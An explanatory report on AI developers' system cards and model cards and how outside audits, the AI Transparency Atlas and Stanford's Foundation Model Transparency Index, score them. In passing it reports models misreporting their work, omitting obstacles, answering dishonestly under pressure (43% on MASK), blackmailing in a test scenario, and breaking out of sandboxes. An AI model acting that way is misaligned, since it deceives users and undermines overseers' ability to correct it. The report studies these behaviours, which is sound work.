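# How AI Developers' Safety Documentation Is Scored, and What Users Can Learn from It

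## What do AI developers publish about a model's safety, and for whom?

Safety documentation is everything an AI developer publishes about a model's risks, tests, limits and safeguards. These models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or operate other software. Developers write the documentation themselves and do most of the testing behind it. For example, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Outside organizations do some of the testing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the next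 version before its release in November 2026.

AI developers began publishing safety documents voluntarily. California and the European Union now legally require some disclosure, and outside researchers score the documents for completeness.

### The documents

A model card is a structured document that describes one model's intended uses, test results and limits. The developer posts it with the model, mainly for people choosing a model to use or build on. A system card is a longer document, normally published on release day, that covers the model, its safeguards, its safety tests and the reasons for releasing it. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and reduce safety risks before deployment. System cards are most useful to safety researchers, regulators, journalists and large business customers.

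A model's risks depend partly on the system it is used in. The same model can run in a search tool, a customer-service assistant and a program that sends emails, each with its own instructions, filters and permissions. A system can also contain several models. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller substitutes and a router that chose among them. Companies use the labels "model card" and "system card" loosely, though. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind often uses the title "model card" for documents with extensive safety testing and risk classifications, so the title alone is a poor guide to the contents.

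A developer's research staff write the technical report for other researchers and engineers, usually publishing it around the time of the model's release. It may describe the model's architecture and training, and it reports scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. According to Samadi, its main claim is about what the developer built and how well it performs. The report may include little about safety.

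The remaining two kinds of document are not tied to a single release. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Regulators and researchers can compare a system card with the framework to check whether the developer followed it. For instance, when OpenAI judged in 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports under its policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers several models, includes notes on unreleased ones, and has redactions.

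A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its models to act. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, and both companies use these documents in training. Developers revise them from time to time, and anyone can consult them to find out whether an odd answer was a mistake or what the developer intended. A specification isn't evidence of how a model actually behaves, so readers need test results to learn that.

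### From two pages to two hundred

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to failures that were discovered only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face, and her later work with colleagues showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. When models came with documentation at all, it gave buyers little warning of such failures.

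Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections. The first gives basic facts such as the model's version and date, and the second describes its intended use. The next five cover the relevant factors, the choice of metrics, the test data, the training data, and the results, which appear under the heading "quantitative analyses". The last two cover ethical questions and any remaining warnings or advice. The "factors" section names the groups of people and the conditions across which performance might vary. The quantitative analyses then give results for each factor and for combinations of factors, so that readers can see a bad result for a group such as older women even when the average is good. Under intended use, a developer also lists uses that are out of scope, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. One example in the proposal is "not for use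 on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word.

The proposal acknowledged that developers might be unable to provide details of their training data, and it did not call for them to reveal proprietary training techniques. Its two worked examples were small models by today's standards, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each did one job, so a developer could describe that job and the model's failure rate in a few lines.

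That format did not suit general-purpose language models, because nobody can list all their uses. Separately, Meta introduced "system cards" in 2022 to explain whole products, and an early one explained how Meta ranks its Instagram feed. OpenAI used the name in 2023 for a document on the risks of GPT-4, which more than fifty outside experts had helped to examine. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o added a scorecard that tied the release to risk levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 similarly tied the release decision to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

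By September 2026, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was more than 200 pages long, and its contents suggest how priorities have changed since the 2019 proposal. Nearly fifty pages assess alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), and about forty describe its abilities. About three cover a test for bias between social groups, which was the proposal's central concern. Whole chapters deal with weapons, hacking and the model's own welfare, none of which were among the proposal's nine sections.

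### One launch day

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 is a typical current case. Most customers would meet the launch post first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has seven headings, which begin with everyday work and professional documents; "Safety and alignment" comes sixth, just ahead of pricing. (Anthropic's post a week earlier, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also has safety in sixth place.)

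The system card came out the same day on a separate website, as web pages and as a PDF. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) opens with a change log and a safety overview, then covers training data, use of the models inside the company, tests for biological, hacking and self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes some unflattering findings from the overview. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse after tests showed they had become less resistant to misuse. The card draws on the Preparedness Framework and the Model Spec, which were already public.

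Developers continue to update safety documents after a model's launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site also collects addenda and updates, and the card for GPT-6 Astra had six entries in its change log within four weeks of its release in September. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication, in part because figures in three sections had the wrong model's name. Publishing a card as a web page makes it easier to correct, but harder to cite and harder to recover its original claims, a problem Samadi raises.

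### Hallucination and deception

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the local library closes on Saturdays. The chatbot has no information about that library and answers "five o'clock" without any sign of doubt, but the library closes at one.

Deception is model behaviour that leads someone to believe something false, when the model's own reasoning or information contradicts it. For example, the chatbot would be deceiving the same person if they asked it to check forty receipts against a spreadsheet and it opened only twelve but reported that all forty matched.

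The library answer can be an honest error. Nothing in the model's working pointed to one o'clock, and it made a plausible guess. It could have avoided the error by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. In the receipts example, the model already had the correct information, since the session record lists twelve opened files. A tester compares what the model told the user with what it had done, read or worked out, and does not have to decide whether it "meant" to mislead.

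Developers test for factual errors and deception separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, in its section on hallucination, a test that replayed conversations users had flagged for factual errors. The testers counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The deception tests appear under alignment. In one, the testers give the model coding tasks and count its false claims about finished work, checks, or tools it did not have. In another, they give the model a question that would normally call for a web search while its search tool is broken, and count the answers that don't mention the broken tool. Such an answer could be entirely correct and still leave the user believing that the model had looked it up.

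OpenAI says deception is especially concerning because a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it. If a model gives the wrong closing time for a library, someone may walk there for nothing, but a second source will expose the error. Falsely reporting that a check was completed is worse in one respect, because it removes the user's reason to look again.

Some failures fit more than one category. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 mentions invented inputs alongside false claims of completed tasks. A model that summarises an attachment it never received has both made something up and contradicted the fact that there was no attachment. Two developers could classify this failure differently, which makes their published rates harder to compare.

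### Compliance, disclosure and truth

The word "compliance" has two meanings in this field. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses it for a score. The paper lists what documentation ought to contain, gives each item a weight, and reports that several leading developers reach 80% compliance, measured as the share of available points their documents earn. Legal compliance means meeting a disclosure duty set by statute or regulation. Anthropic uses this sense in the name of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

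A score of 80% does not show whether a developer obeyed or broke the law. The score is easy to mistake for a legal finding, especially because Mamirov and colleagues took part of their list from the EU's AI Act. But an auditor's list can include items that no statute requires, and a regulator can demand material that the public never sees.

Neither kind of compliance shows that a published statement is true, or that the model is safe. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra included results on HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions. On 22 September, nineteen days after publication, the company revised Astra's figures because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. An auditor checking only whether the card reported a health evaluation would have passed the card both before and after the correction. Even the corrected scores don't show whether a particular patient should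 rely on the model's advice about chest pain.

### Three groups of readers

Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards for seven kinds of reader, from machine-learning specialists to "impacted individuals", who might use a card to seek a remedy for harm. Three groups are enough here, because they make competing demands on the documents.

Regulators and researchers need enough evidence to disagree with the developer. Mowshowitz, who reads each new card at length and compares it with the last, is one such reader. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he accepted Anthropic's judgement that the model did not reach the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, disputed a separate judgement about autonomy, and complained that the card did not make clear what result would have crossed the biological threshold. Readers like him want methods, thresholds and raw results, even if the card runs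 to 200 pages.

Downstream deployers are businesses or public bodies that build a product or service on another company's model. A hospital that buys a chatbot needs to know whether the published results apply to the version and set-up it will run, and often they apply only in part. OpenAI ran its deception tests on GPT-6 Astra without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to discourage deception. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5.1 and others on the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.1, and labelled which model each test used. Deployers also add their own instructions, data and tools, which no developer's card can cover.

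End users use the finished product, usually without choosing or seeing the model behind it. They want to know how often it is wrong and which answers to check, and a system card answers these questions badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its hallucination section come from unusually difficult conversations and do not represent ordinary use. In Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the section on factual hallucinations begins on page 122. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) noted a concern that model cards suited practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect. A patient who asks the hospital's chatbot about a prescription may not know which company's card to look for.

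## How does an automated audit turn public documents into a compliance score?

A transparency audit is an outside assessment that scores what a developer discloses against a fixed list, without testing the model itself. Doing this by hand is slow because system cards are long and some relevant facts may be in a blog post or a code repository. The AI Transparency Atlas uses software for both the searching and the scoring. Mamirov and colleagues used it in 2025 to score 50 models for less than three dollars.

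The Atlas counts only information that anyone can find online. It describes Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, as dependent on developers' cooperation. That was only partly true by December 2025, when the Stanford team prepared its own reports on six of the thirteen companies it assessed, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

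### The list and its weights

Mamirov and colleagues developed their list by comparing the documentation of five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, with the original proposal for model cards. They also drew on the Stanford index and on Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which lists what certain technical documentation must contain. Their list has eight sections and 36 indicators. An indicator is one item on an audit's list, with a rule for when a disclosure satisfies it. Each indicator is worth a fixed number of points, for a total of 100.

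| Section | Points | Indicators | Where most of the points are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | 9 | Hallucinations, deception, jailbreaks, disallowed content (4 each) |
| Critical risk | 20 | 5 | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking (5 each); manipulation, child safety (4 each) |
| Model details | 15 | 9 | Architecture (4), overview (3), version and distribution forms (2 each) |
| Model data | 15 | 3 | Training dataset (7), data processing (6) |
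| Intended use | 10 | 3 | Main uses (5), out-of-scope uses (3) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | 3 | 2 each |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | 3 | Hardware, software (2 each) |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, and "disallowed content" is material the developer forbids the model to produce.

Mamirov and colleagues chose the weights to reflect how much each disclosure matters for safety and governance, but they report no survey or calculation behind the individual numbers. Some of the choices are debatable, such as giving a developer seven points for describing its training dataset but four for describing how it tested for deception. The weighting also matters less than Mamirov and colleagues suggest. Hallucination and deception together make up 8% of the Atlas score, compared with 5.6% if all 36 indicators counted equally.

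### From a search to a score

The software works through the list of indicators for one model at a time. For the jailbreak indicator, it first writes search queries to find that model's jailbreak tests. It sends them to the Perplexity Search API, a commercial service that lets programs search the web, and gets back passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, each with its source.

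Three language models then read the passages independently, and each chooses a label. "Detailed" means the information is substantive, specific and actionable, "Mentioned" means it is present but superficial or vague, and "Absent" means the search found nothing relevant. The final label is the one chosen by at least two models. Mamirov and colleagues do not name the models or give a rule for cases where all three disagree.

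The last step turns labels into points. According to the paper, superficial statements receive lower scores than full disclosures, but it gives no point value for "Mentioned", the label for information that is present but vague. The project's public dashboard, AI Transparency Atlas, has a different rule. A model gets all the points for an indicator if the information is present and none if it is absent, with "no partial scores", according to the site. Under that rule, one vague sentence apparently earns as much as a full test report.

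The published scores are consistent with a rule that gives each indicator either full marks or none. The dashboard lists section scores for individual models, and all eight on its opening page match totals of whole indicators. The scores alone don't establish whether "Mentioned" earns full marks or none, but the dashboard's wording indicates that it earns full marks.

The compliance score is then the sum of the points for every indicator that the software marked as present. For example, Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 61%. Converted from percentages to points, its section scores on the dashboard are 14 of 15 for model details, 6 of 6 for inputs and outputs, 13 of 15 for data, 2 of 5 for implementation, 7 of 10 for intended use, 11 of 20 for critical risk, 4 of 25 for safety evaluation and 4 of 4 for risk mitigations.

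### What the Atlas found

Mamirov and colleagues report that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reach about 80% compliance, and a chart in the paper puts Meta in the same group. Most providers fall below 60%. Each figure is an average over a company's models, so it depends partly on which models the auditors included. Scores can differ a good deal within one company. Adding up the dashboard's section scores gives 86% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79% for the still older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

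In the paper's results for safety-critical categories, the 50 models together lost the most points on deception (148), hallucination (124) and child safety evaluations (116). Each of these three indicators carries 4 points per model, so the models could lose at most 200 points on each. Their losses were therefore 74%, 62% and 58% of the available points.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, dividing those losses by four shows that 37 models earned no points for deception, 31 earned none for hallucination and 29 earned none for child safety. If a bare mention is enough to earn the points, the software found nothing relevant for those models, which would be a worse gap than "poorly documented" suggests.

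This result has two limitations. First, the labels include no "not applicable", although the 50 models include vision models as well as chatbots. A deception test may make little sense for a model that only sorts images, but the model still loses four points if its documentation doesn't mention one. Second, ranking topics by points lost mixes how often developers omit a topic with how heavily the Atlas weights it. An indicator worth two points can account for at most 100 lost points across 50 models, so it could never rank above child safety, even if every developer ignored it. The shares of models are more informative than the totals because they don't depend on the weights.

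A developer could score 92% overall without publishing anything about hallucination or deception, the field's two best-known failures, because together they are worth only eight points. If it also omitted child safety, it could score 88%, which is still above the average that the paper reports for the leading companies. The omission is easier to see in the section score for safety evaluation, where a model without the points for hallucination and deception can earn at most 17 of 25, or 68%, which the dashboard classes as "moderate coverage". Qwen3-Max earned only 4 of those 25 points, so it cannot have received credit for both topics, yet its total of 61% is higher than most providers' averages.

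### Model cards on Hugging Face

Mamirov and colleagues also studied 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download. Their study followed a much larger one of the same site, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). The larger study found that in October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

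Liang and colleagues used software that detected each section of a card by its keywords. It found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of the cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and in 542 of those the text appeared to come from a model-building tool that inserts it automatically.

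The same researchers tested whether a better card affects how much people use a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. In one batch, of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The other batch, of 26, showed no clear effect, possibly because the following weeks included Thanksgiving. The experiment is too small to settle the question, and a download does not show that anyone read the card.

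In the 2025 sample of 100 cards, more than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, about 60% bias and about 20% interpretability (how people can make sense of the model's inner workings). The paper reports that several critical topics fell below 50%, but among the figures given in its text, only interpretability did. There is stronger evidence that coverage lacked depth, since many cards raised safety, bias and limitations without going into detail. The two studies can't be combined to show progress since 2022, because they used different samples and different ways of deciding whether a topic was present.

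The 100 cards contained 947 different section names. Mamirov and colleagues grouped them with fuzzy matching, which pairs similar but not identical text, and found 97 names for information about usage, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and 8 for the licence. A program that compares models by looking for the heading "Intended use" will miss a card that gives the same information under "Applications".

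As a remedy, Mamirov and colleagues propose that developers publish a machine-readable file alongside the usual PDF or web page. The file would be in JSON, a text format that attaches a standard label to every piece of information. It would cover 20 to 30 essential fields, such as the model's name and version, a summary of its training data, the benchmarks used, known limitations and safety measures. The researchers rejected three alternatives. They thought that a completely new documentation standard would add to the many that already exist, that voluntary writing advice would not fix inconsistent formats, and that a single worldwide regulation would take too long.

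Standard files would remove much of the guesswork from an audit like the Atlas, because a program could read the hallucination field directly instead of searching the web for it. But developers could still leave the field blank. *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, applies a similar idea to test results, with structured records covering 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. An accompanying guide from EvalEval, a research coalition that studies AI evaluation, estimates that only about 3% of the scores have complete documentation of the test setup.

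### Presence and truth

The Atlas's compliance score, like any other, does not show that the published information is true. All three language models could reasonably label a false error rate "Detailed" if it came with a convincing account of the method. The score also does not depend on whether a test result was good or bad.

xAI's Grok 4 shows what this means in practice. The dashboard gives it all 25 points for safety evaluation and 18 of 20 for critical risk, and its section scores add up to 93.5%, the highest of the eight models on the opening page. The indicators under critical risk are worth 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 points, so a model can lose exactly two points there only by missing the two-point indicator, which is privacy. Grok 4 must therefore have received full marks for child safety evaluations, as well as for hallucinations and deception.

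xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) clearly earns the points for deception. It describes a test called MASK, which puts 1,000 questions to a model under pressure to lie and compares its answers with what it says it believes in a neutral setting. The version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to other businesses was dishonest at a rate of 43%. That is a useful disclosure and a poor result, and a rate of 1% would have earned the same four points.

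The other two topics are harder to explain. The card reports no hallucination test. It lists child sexual abuse material among the requests that the model should refuse and that xAI's filters block, but gives no separate result for child safety. The Atlas may have found a fuller account on the other public pages it searches, or a passing reference may have been enough.

The score also doesn't reflect when documentation was published. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), and the model card is dated 20 August. Someone choosing a model on launch day would have had much less safety information than a score calculated in December implies.

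### How much a majority vote is worth

Using three language models instead of one guards against individual mistakes, but how well it works depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each is right 92% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is 0.92³ + 3 × 0.92² × 0.08, or about 98%.

In practice, language models tend to go wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their majority vote reached only 93%. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers express the overlap as an effective number of judges:

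effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The correlation was 0.56 for these three models, so together they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found the same pattern in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with those of 100 people. The panel was equivalent to about two independent votes, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. On one set of sentence pairs, the models were right only 91% of the time when all nine agreed.

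Neither experiment involved safety documentation. Deciding whether a passage describes a jailbreak test may well be easier than judging which of two answers is better, so the exact figures do not apply to the Atlas. The Atlas also has a source of shared error that the experiments lacked, because all three of its models read the same search results. If the search misses the relevant PDF, all three will mark the information as absent, and no voting rule can correct that.

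Comparing the labels with human judgements would show how often this happens, but Mamirov and colleagues report no such comparison. They write that they validated the software by running it on many kinds of model. This shows that it can process varied documents, but not that its labels are right.

Researchers have checked related tools against human experts. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, some with deliberate legal faults. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to comply with a particular article of the EU's AI Act. Ten language models then rated the same excerpts. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Another, o3 mini, rated 54.2% of excerpts above the experts' median and 1.7%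 below it. *PASTA* (2026) scores model card sections against five laws and policies, and its scores agreed closely with the judgments of three human experts.

These results are encouraging for automated scoring, since a good model can come close to expert opinion when given the right text. They also show that each tool needs its own check, because a lenient model like o3 mini would inflate almost all of an audit's scores, and nobody could tell from the scores alone. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, so even a human baseline leaves some uncertainty. To check the Atlas, a few people could reasonably start by searching for and labeling all 36 indicators for ten models, which comes to 360 decisions per person.

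### The list and its legal baseline

Mamirov and colleagues refer throughout to 23 subsections, their word for indicators, but their table contains 36. They almost certainly used 36, because the dashboard's section counts add up to that number and the points in the table total 100 only if all 36 subsections are included. The error doesn't change any model's score, but it would confuse anyone trying to reproduce the audit.

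Using Annex IV as a baseline is a more serious weakness. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, that list applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes tools for screening job applicants or scoring credit. Most of the best-known entries in the Atlas are general-purpose models, for which the AI Act has a separate list, Annex XI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces that annex, which begins with the model's tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture, inputs and outputs, and licence.

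The Atlas's indicators only partly match the annexes. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page includes human oversight measures, signed test reports and a plan for monitoring the system after its release, but the Atlas scores none of these separately. The Atlas does cover hallucination, deception and jailbreaks, which Annex IV does not name. Both include more descriptive items, such as the version, the architecture and the origin of the training data. The Atlas has no indicator for the licence or the acceptable use policy, although both are in Annex XI. Its list may still be sensible for readers of safety documentation.

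### Can developers game the score?

Any published scoring rule gives developers a reason to write for the score. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that a company could concentrate on the sections worth the most points and neglect the rest, but they think the risk is limited. They argue that the Atlas requires substantive information, so a section heading with little under it will score poorly. They add that the three language models assess how good a disclosure is as well as whether it exists, and that comparisons with rivals and with earlier versions will expose companies that disclose selectively.

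The dashboard's scoring rule undermines the first two reasons. The language models distinguish "Detailed" from "Mentioned", but the score loses that distinction if both labels earn full points. A company could then earn four points with one sentence acknowledging that its model sometimes hallucinates. The argument from comparison is better, because a reader who compares two companies' documents will notice that only one contains test results. But the reader has to go back to the documents to see this, since the scores would be identical. Tracking changes between versions was still a plan when the paper appeared.

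Developers can also now fill a section with very little effort. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a tool that generates a complete model card from a model's source code in under a minute. Such tools can be helpful, and the automatic environmental sections found by Liang and colleagues gave many readers information they would not otherwise have had. But when a tool can write a section, the section's presence is weak evidence that the developer has put any work into the subject.

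Gaming the score would do less harm if points were harder to earn. A company that ran a real hallucination test just to raise its score would still leave its customers better informed. The Atlas could encourage such tests by giving "Mentioned" half the points or none. This would require no new searches, because the software already assigns the labels. Under the current rule, someone who sees four points for hallucinations still has to open the developer's documents to learn whether the developer ran a test.

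## What does the Foundation Model Transparency Index measure, and why did scores fall?

Researchers at Stanford and three other American universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an audit that relies on human scorers. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for many products. The team scores each developer on 100 indicators, which go well beyond safety documentation to include topics such as energy use and whistleblower policies. It publishes the rule, the evidence and its reasoning for every point it awards or refuses, which makes its scores much easier to dispute than the Atlas's.

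The index has had three editions. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered ten companies, which averaged 37 points out of 100. Seven months later, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) covered 14 companies, which averaged 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered 13 companies, and the average fell to 40.69. It came out in December 2025 and appeared in a journal in 2026. As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition is still the latest.

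### From a question to a score

Thirty-four of the indicators concern what goes into a model, mostly training data and computing power. Another thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company releases it. The last thirty-six cover use and impact, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles reports of misuse. Each indicator earns one point or none. Only five come under the heading of risks, and another five cover safeguards added to the model.

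For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and asked each to answer all 100 questions in a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

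A company can earn points for facts it had never published, because Stanford puts the finished reports online. In 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The index therefore produces some of the transparency it measures, and a company that refuses to participate gives up an easy way to earn points.

The team wrote the reports itself for six important companies that did not submit one: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Two people searched each company's public documents, and the team separately ran an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 over the same material. When Wan and colleagues compared the results, they found that the agent had missed information found by the people on an average of 8 indicators per company, while the people had missed information found by the agent on an average of 13. The agent did best with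 facts scattered over many web pages and worst with facts deep in long technical documents. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, so experts had to review everything it found, and people decided all the published scores.

Two team members scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond, and many argued their case in long email exchanges and meetings. They clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators each, which raised the average score by 9.71 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. A quarter of the final average came from these replies, so a company that ignored the team's email probably scored lower than it could have.

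### How the team decides one risk indicator

Indicator 48, "Risks evaluation", for example, measures whether the developer tests the model's risks before release and publishes the results at release. To earn the point, the developer must give "precise quantifications of the model's behavior" for most of the risks it lists under indicator 47.

The team also supplies a sample answer, in which an imaginary company lists five risks: misinformation, harassment, hacking, biological weapons design, and leaks of personal information. The company then reports how often attacks produced each kind of harmful output on HarmBench, a public safety test. The rates range from 0.01 for harassment to 0.12 for biological weapons.

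Anthropic earned the point for Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites dozens of results from the model's system card, including rates of harmless responses, bias scores and resistance to jailbreaks. It also cites the finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a test scenario. As with the Atlas, the point doesn't depend on whether the results are good.

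The rule is stricter than the Atlas's in one way, because a sentence admitting that a model sometimes gives harmful answers would fail. But the company writes the list of risks that the team judges it against, so a short list is easier to satisfy. The imaginary company could have tested for three of its five risks and still passed.

Anthropic failed indicator 50, which covers outside testing before release. It had named several testers, including Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes, but had not disclosed the terms of the work, such as who controls publication of the results. The indicator requires those terms, along with any payments between the parties. The scorers were more lenient on indicator 51, which requires statistics on everyone contracted to assess risks. Anthropic got that point for a list of names. Readers can see such inconsistencies because the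 scorers' reasoning is published.

### The 2025 scores

The scores range from 14 to 95. They apply to the companies' flagship models as of May 2025. Most of the companies have since replaced those models, so the scores are a poor guide to the documentation for current ones.

| Company | Model | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
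| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | down by less than 10 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | First scored in 2025 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | First scored in 2025 | Index team |
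| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | First scored in 2025 | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | First scored in 2025 | Index team |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. Those must be slips, because the thirteen scores average 40.69 only with 46 and 31.)

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. The company earned every point for training data and computing power, where Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and it met six indicators that no other company met. It also estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build; only Writer gave a comparable figure. Nearly all of IBM's answers copy the format of the team's sample answers, so the company was clearly writing for the scorers, but it still had to supply real information. The Stanford centre that houses the index discloses partnerships with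 IBM and Google and says they did not affect the scores.

Most of the other well-known companies are in the middle. Their totals are low in large part because of the 34 indicators on inputs, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three points. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same statement that the information is proprietary. Its total was 46, but it earned three of the five points for risks and four of the five for safeguards, so it disclosed more about safety than its total suggests.

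Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI have fallen from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two. Over the same period, AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 66 and Amazon's from 12 to 39.

### How much of the fall is real?

Stanford announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), but noted in the text that the criteria had changed. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford's annual AI Index, cites the drop from 58 to 40 as evidence that disclosure has declined.

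About two-thirds of the drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions averaged about 49 in 2025, and the published changes imply that they averaged about 55 in 2024, a fall of 5 or 6 points. The exact figure is uncertain because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says only that AI21 Labs dropped by less than ten points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by about eight more points. The remaining three points were lost because the companies that were scored in 2024 but not in 2025 had scored higher than the rest.

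The average fell by 5 or 6 points because Meta and Mistral scored much lower than before. The other seven companies rose by about 2 points on average, but only because IBM and Writer gained so much. The remaining five all scored lower.

The indicators also changed. Only 9 of the 100 are the same as in 2024. Fifty-five are new, and the team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Some became harder. Under the old rules, a company earned a point for any clear description of several of the model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities it deliberately trained for in the later stages of development. Other indicators became easier. For several data questions, a company has to name only its five largest sources, and for some others it can earn the point by saying which partner holds the missing information. Wan and colleagues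 don't report how the 2024 answers would have scored under the new rules, so nobody can say how much the changes lowered scores.

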